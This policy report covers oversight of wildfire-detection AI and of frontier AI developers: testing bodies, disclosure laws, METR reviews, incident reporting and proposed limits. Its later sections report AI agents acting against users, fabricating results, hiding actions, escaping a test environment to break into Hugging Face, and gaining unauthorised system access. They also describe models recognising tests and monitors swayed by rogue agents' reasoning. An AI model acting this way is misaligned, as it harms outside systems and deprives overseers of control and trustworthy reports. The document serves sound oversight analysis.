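Predicting where a fire will go is also still mostly a human job. Mother Jones reports that fire managers have no AI system they can rely on to predict a wildfire's movement. In a May 2026 study, a University of Idaho team flew a drone with a thermal camera over a grassland fire and used the images to train models that predicted the fire's spread well over short periods. But the fire was a prescribed burn, which fire managers light deliberately in conditions where they expect to be able to control it. Simpler tools already help. During a 2022 fire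 in Colorado, a Forest Service machine-learning model showed that crews had a better chance of stopping the fire on its western side, and commanders planned accordingly.

Drones are further along than prediction. The Forest Service uses them to map fires and find hidden embers, as it did on steep slopes at Montana's Sand Creek Fire in August 2026. It is also testing robot vehicles that carry up to 800 pounds of hoses, tools and water. They drove over rough ground in Georgia in June but are not ready for routine use.

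Warnings to residents can fail even without AI. In January 2025 Los Angeles County meant to warn people near one fire but sent the alert to nearly 10 million. Two days earlier, residents of western Altadena received no evacuation order until hours after the Eaton Fire started, and nearly all of the 19 people it killed died there. Software that recommends evacuations could make either mistake. An agency cannot prevent both by setting the software to recommend more or fewer evacuations, because people who are evacuated unnecessarily learn to ignore the next order.

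The British government wants to connect several of these steps. After a record number of wildfires in 2026, it announced a Wildfires AI Unit in the National Situation Centre, which supports the government's emergency committee. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Turns to AI Wildfire Detection* (2026), the unit will detect fires, track their spread and coordinate the response. It is too new to have results yet. The government is also working with the Met Office, the national weather service, on better warnings.

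### Who checks the software before use

No agency like the FDA appears to oversee software that detects wildfires or recommends where to send crews. Home smoke alarms get more outside scrutiny, since American building codes generally require a model that a recognised laboratory has tested against a published standard.

In most cases, the buyer of an AI system is also the one who tests it. CAL FIRE tested its fire detection software in 2023, and all 21 of its dispatch centres got access that September, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*. CAL FIRE knows its dispatchers' needs better than any outsider, but according to ALERTCalifornia it had already put more than $20 million into the camera network, so it had some reason to hope the trial would succeed. A small fire department may not have the staff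 to run a trial at all. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but departments don't have to use it.

The European Union will come closer to a system of checks when its duties for high-risk AI start to apply in December 2027. Even then, the company that provides dispatch software will normally assess its own compliance.

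### American rules for the government's own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees those agencies, issued it in April. The rules bind the Forest Service but not state agencies such as CAL FIRE.

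The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's safety or rights. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the safety-critical work of emergency services, or for moving robots that could seriously injure someone. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the supplier keeps its code secret, the agency must still test the system, for example by giving it sample images. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and stop using it if it does not comply with the rules. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously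 impede critical work.

For a fire camera, these steps would cover much of what a regulator would want to know, although the reviewer would still work for the agency. But each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact. The Interior Department, which manages large areas of public land and has its own fire service, promised risk assessments and regular audits for high-impact systems (Department of the Interior, 2025). Yet its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses, so none of its systems receives these checks.

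Interior does benefit from AI in firefighting. *Fire Restrictions*, a notice from Interior's Bureau of Land Management, describes AI cameras that watch for smoke in Oregon and Washington. The department may not count these cameras because outside partners run them or because a person confirms each alarm. The government's personnel office made a similar argument about hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office advised agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews it.

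The argument is reasonable for false alarms but not for missed fires, which officials can't review because the software never flags them. OMB lists AI that "silently declines to take an action" as a source of risk, and says AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. Interior would have a stronger case if people were watching the same hills without the software.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch off their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a few seem to have missed the deadline. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 90 high-impact systems in use and filled in the compliance details for each.

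OMB has since added rules without replacing M-25-21. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it could apply to a program that summarises emergency calls but not to one that only looks for smoke. The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, still cites M-25-21 in its *Super Intelligence Inventory*.

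### Buying AI and depending on suppliers

Where no regulator reviews an AI system, the contract is often an agency's best chance to demand evidence. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs how federal agencies buy AI. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* explains that the memorandum requires agencies to involve legal, technical, privacy and operational staff in the purchase. For language models, agencies must also get the supplier's documents on training, risks and test scores, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

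In M-25-21, OMB advises agencies to keep the rights to their data, avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier, and make sure suppliers do not train their systems on the test data. A fire agency should also require the supplier to announce every software update, and it should test each new version on recordings of past fires before dispatchers rely on it.

Fire agencies can measure missed cases more easily than hospitals can, because most fires that matter are eventually discovered. An agency can compare its list of confirmed fires with the camera records and count the fires that were in view but raised no alarm. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 250 confirmed fires. California has that many wildfires in about 12 days, so even if cameras can see only half of them, the state could detect such a fall in less than a month.

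The Interior Department's experience with drones shows the risk of depending on suppliers. From January 2020 to October 2022, the department banned the purchase and non-emergency use of drones from companies in countries the US government regards as adversaries. Its bureaus halted all non-emergency flights and, Howard testified, afterwards had too few drones to resume them fully. Camera networks also need power and data links, which a large fire can destroy, so dispatchers need to plan and practise working without the cameras.

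Camera coverage partly depends on who pays. Daily Dispatch's *NV Energy partners with University of Nevada, Reno* reports that NV Energy, an electricity company, is funding 53 more cameras in Nevada by the end of 2026, some of which will go on its power lines. Utilities have good reason to buy cameras because their lines can start fires. In 2019 the Californian utility PG&E agreed to pay victims of such fires $13.5 billion. A remote forest with no power lines and few residents has no such sponsor, even though people are less likely to notice a fire there early.

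### Audit, liability and reviews after a fire

Auditors can examine an AI system that no regulator has approved, but only if they know it exists. The Interior Department's inspector general found that the department had no comprehensive inventory of its AI, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Department of the Interior Outlines Progress in AI and Machine Learning* (2025). The department has since published an inventory. GAO has examined fire detection technology more broadly and concluded that the most cost-effective combination is hard to identify because agencies are still assessing some of the technologies.

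Fire agencies face little pressure from liability. California law protects public bodies from claims over failing to provide fire protection or over the condition of their firefighting equipment. Federal law protects many decisions that involve official discretion, and M-25-21 gives the public no new rights. This protection is reasonable, since commanders who feared lawsuits might avoid difficult decisions. But a family whose house burned after a missed alarm would probably have to sue the AI system's supplier, whose contract with the agency may limit what it promised.

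Reviews after a fire are therefore especially important. Los Angeles County hired a consultancy to study its evacuation alerts in the January 2025 fires, which found that the rules were unclear about who should decide to send a warning. A similar review of an AI system would need the original images, the software version, every alert and the name of anyone who dismissed one. Agencies have to arrange before a fire for these records to be saved, and a contract can require the supplier to save them. After a recommendation from GAO, the Forest Service and Interior now have criteria for choosing which past fires to review. They could expand the criteria to include any large fire that a camera should have detected but did not report.

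### When crews and aircraft are the bottleneck

Early detection reduces damage only if firefighters can reach the fire. A British parliamentary committee found that some regions had received no air support during major fires, and that the country struggled to coordinate resources when several large fires broke out at once. An AI unit could help with coordination, but it cannot provide more aircraft. The government's plan also gives military aircraft a permanent firefighting role and provides up to £45 million for specialist teams and protective equipment.

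The US Forest Service's main wildfire budget supports about 11,000 firefighters, 900 engines, 108 helicopters and up to 18 airtankers (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts*, 2026). In a bad week, these must be split among fires across the country. California's governor, a critic of the Trump administration, says the service has lost 10% of all its positions and a quarter of its positions outside direct firefighting (EIN Presswire, *California is stepping up by deploying more than 2,800 personnel and equipment*).

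California has spent far more on people than on cameras. CAL FIRE grew from about 8,500 positions in 2019 to 14,000 in 2026, and its yearly budget rose from $2.6 billion to $4.9 billion. It contributed at least $24 million to the camera network between 2019 and 2024, or roughly a tenth of a percent of its spending. At that price, the cameras are worth buying if they prevent even an occasional large fire. They would have made little difference in Los Angeles in January 2025, because residents reported the fires almost immediately, and strong winds spread the flames and grounded firefighting aircraft.

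## Finding out what the leading developers are building

Almost all the evidence about a new frontier model is on the developer's own computers, including the test scores, the training records and the logs of what the company's AI agents did. In most cases the developer decides what officials may see. Governments therefore have no check like the one a fire agency has when it compares its cameras' alerts with the fires it later discovers.

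### Models that only employees use

Companies often use their most capable models for months before releasing them. Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the meantime, Anthropic offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by early November the company had trained three more models that it had not released.

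The delay gave Anthropic's partners time to secure their systems, so it probably made the public safer. It also left outsiders further behind in knowing what Anthropic had built. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, as METR estimates, outsiders miss as much progress in a four-month delay as they used to miss in an eight-month one.

Models can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. No law required the four companies to take part in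 the study.

### CAISSI

The US government sees unreleased models mainly through CAISSI, the testing unit in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to its tests in 2024. In May 2026 the unit, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure everything a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. CAISSI can also test in classified settings, which is an advantage over private evaluators, who may not be allowed to know whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct.

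CAISI can therefore check a company's claims about a model independently, usually shortly before release. But the agreements are voluntary, so CAISI depends on the company to hand the model over in time. Testing a nearly finished model also reveals little about how the company's employees have been using it.

The tests are immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Jake Taylor, who set up the center and now runs an AI company, wants the government to test models against public benchmarks. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI is not growing as fast as AI's capabilities.

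Developers can train their models on the questions in public benchmarks. CAISSI and the company Scale AI kept the questions secret for DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. A government could publish its methods and keep the questions secret, as exam boards do. Scale published the DualChem results, however, and almost half of Scale belongs to Meta, whose models CAISSI may have to judge.

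CAISI, the AI center at the US standards agency NIST, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

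The White House is also starting to oversee the center more directly. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, the Associated Press reports, the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

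Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

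The hope of more influence is reasonable, because a warning that reaches the president's advisers before a release can do more good than a report published afterwards. A center with $10 million and no permanent head could do little to defend its independence anyway. But the commerce secretary had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI around April, and by August the public reports had stopped. The turnover of directors may be the reason. If publication does not resume under a permanent director, the critics' explanation will be much more plausible.

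### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute does similar work with far more money. The government gives it about £66 million a year, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. In 2025 Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's best model, only after releasing the model to the public.

The British institute publishes much more than CAISSI does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was becoming harder. They needed 10 minutes to find a method that worked on many harmful requests for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Other governments and companies can use these findings without repeating the tests.

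In 2026 the institute also published a report on an agent that did something unsanctioned in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the agent was running on Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had not yet examined the records. The British public therefore heard of the incident from a government body before Anthropic had finished its analysis.

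We can't tell from CAISI's 40 evaluations and the institute's 30 models which body does more, because an evaluation can last an afternoon or two months.

### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

Disclosure laws require companies to share information whether or not they want to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known American example. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

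| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Company publishes a report by the day of release | AI Office can demand technical documents |
| Models used only inside the company | Company sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Mostly outside the Act |
| Serious incidents | Company reports within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Company reports "without undue delay" |
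| Power to check | No right to test the model | AI Office can test the model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California receives information about models that only employees use, but it has to trust the company's summary. The AI Office can test a model, but the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

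Both also rely on the company to assess its own risks. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the removal and keep the original for five years. The state can then establish what a company knew, which is useful in a lawsuit but comes too late to prevent harm.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on the risks of each new model around the time of release, and to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

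### Incident reports and the break-in at Hugging Face

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents were out of their test environment for two months before anybody realised what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

| When | Who learned about it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The two months before discovery | Nobody | |
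| July 2026 | The public, and EU officials with them | OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| July and August | Three outside researchers | What the agents did in one week, from a few days' work in OpenAI's offices |
| Late August | The public | The researchers' 91-page report on that week, and OpenAI's 38-page account of the whole period |

OpenAI invited the researchers and set their terms. Two of them work for METR and the third was a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not study the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how the agents first got out and why nobody noticed.

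About 1,200 agents took part, and they left more records than three people could read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to analyze them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers did not notice the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

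Anthropic had a similar problem with its own records. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person working full time would need about 85 years to read that many at one minute each. Anthropic found nothing else as serious, but this conclusion depends on Claude's ability to judge the behaviour of other copies of Claude.

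METR's request for the records revealed an incident that Anthropic had overlooked for seven months. No reporting deadline would have revealed it, because the deadlines start only on the day an incident is discovered.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained to The Indian Express that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". That is true under federal law, but SB 53 makes some reports compulsory, though it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents tried to keep their plans secret, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident meets that test. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

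Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for earthquakes, floods and wildfires. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report honestly, but a hospital using a model involved in an incident may not hear about the problem for a year.

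METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and study their training data to find out why an agent misbehaved. Aviation accident investigators have comparable access to wreckage and maintenance records without needing an invitation from the airline.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

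METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of what outsiders can learn with the company's cooperation. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing regular reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models. METR first reviewed the February report's section on whether AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

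Anthropic's next report came in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that the public version omitted, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

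METR's third review was much deeper. For 11 weeks, until late October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed employees, but did not ask to try the models themselves. They estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight.

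Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It redacted heavily, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. Readers can therefore see that METR is worried, but they don't have enough information to judge whether the worry is justified.

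Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR fears. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but it does not apply to a government that reads them in confidence, as tax inspectors and drug reviewers routinely do with trade secrets.

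The review also showed how a careful public statement can mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as a factor of 1.3.

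The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may not have changed the outcome, since Anthropic had been preparing its own analysis, but without METR the public would have had only the company's account.

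METR does not charge for its work and is funded by donations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it does accept free use of the companies' models. METR needs access more than money, and a company can withdraw access from an evaluator it finds too critical.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is meant to make outside checks normal at six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards are settled.

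Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Without a law, officials have no right to read an auditor's report, and a company that dislikes its auditor can look for another.

Financial auditing had the same weakness. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million for auditing and consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no such board, and no agreed standards like the accounting rules that Andersen was supposed to apply.

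Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires, at least with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic has given up its right to block their findings and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of the autumn reviews, and OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

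Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot send its inspectors away. They also report to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. The arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if the law guaranteed the evaluators' access and a regulator received the unredacted findings.

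Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own. CAISSI could keep running the classified tests, which private auditors cannot do. It could also repeat a sample of the auditors' other work, though $10 million a year would pay for only a small sample.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him saying such resignations have become "something of a cliché". They can still have an effect. The Associated Press notes that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about AI.

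A government can't predict when whistleblowers will come forward, and they often do so only after leaving the company. Former employees have seen only part of the company and may have grievances, but a government can check what they say if it has the power to demand documents, as the AI Office does. Investigators can also use an employee's account to decide which documents to demand, and it may be most useful for that.

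SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned.

The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not qualify. The warning must be about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and it must go to managers or public authorities, not journalists. Robinson's complaint was mostly about the culture at AI companies, and he made it in public, so SB 53 would probably not have protected him if he had stayed.

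Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous tips. Most frontier developers do their research in California, so European employment law may not cover the employer or the job of someone who sends a tip.

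## Setting limits and making them binding

Information about a dangerous model helps only if somebody can stop or slow its developer. The six kinds of limit below, ordered from weakest to strongest, are in use or have serious backers.

| Limit | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company's own concern | The company | Whatever convinces the company | The company can drop it |
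| Liability | Harm, or sometimes the threat of it | Judges and juries | Proof that carelessness caused the harm | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
| Court order | Imminent danger from one model | A judge | Proof about that model | Proof may come too late |
| Licence | Training, using or selling a model above a threshold | A regulator | The developer's proof of safety | Developers stay just below the threshold, or officials favour their friends |
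| Chip control | Exporting or using many advanced chips | Trade officials | Sales and location records | Smuggling, rented chips, more efficient training |
| Prohibition | Building a system that meets a legal definition | A regulator and the criminal courts | Tests of what the system can do | Secret work, or selective prosecution under a vague definition |

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in one incident an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether rivals were taking similar care.

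Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, putting off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

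Outsiders cannot check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and that it alone decides what counts as safety research. The delay is probably real, because the company had already described it to investors in October, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The 14-day rule may be more useful as a trial of the longer version that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

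### OpenAI's proposed limit

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could move as safety methods improved. The two argue that even an AI system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities grew far beyond what people can understand.

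Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over N pieces

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as developers learned to train the same model with fewer chips.

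Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but objected that loss measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

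| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger models do better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, though he concedes they are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

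Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's own data support him. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist behind the proposal, accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI would combine it with other tests, and Kaplan would also use several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, so they mostly disagree about how much weight to give perplexity. Neither company's measurements would bind anyone yet, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do.

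### Liability and lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable company would have done more and that doing so would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's published account of the break-in should provide some of the evidence.

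Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had filed a more ambitious suit in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

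Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's main unfair competition statute have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits may meet it. They will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt most of an industry over a catastrophe that has not happened. If the suit succeeds, executives elsewhere may decide to stop warning the public.

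Liability deters the largest harms least, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Amodei wants to keep liability even for companies that comply with AI laws, but he says it is not enough by itself, in a passage that Mowshowitz reprints in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Court orders against a single model

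In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

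The word "imminent" would exclude many serious dangers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, at an unknown time in the next few years. The expected toll is 200 deaths, but a judge could easily find that the danger isn't imminent. And if a developer overlooks a problem for two months, as OpenAI did before the break-in came to light, nobody can ask for an order in time.

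*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists further obstacles. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by being lenient.

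The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is stronger. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But it also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" before the secretary can act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

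Anthropic has reason to fear officials who can act without a judge. The Pentagon banned the company in February. In June, US export controls forced it to suspend its two most advanced models, a suspension that The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates from 12 June to 1 July. The US government can therefore already stop a frontier model within days, but it relied on a law meant for trade.

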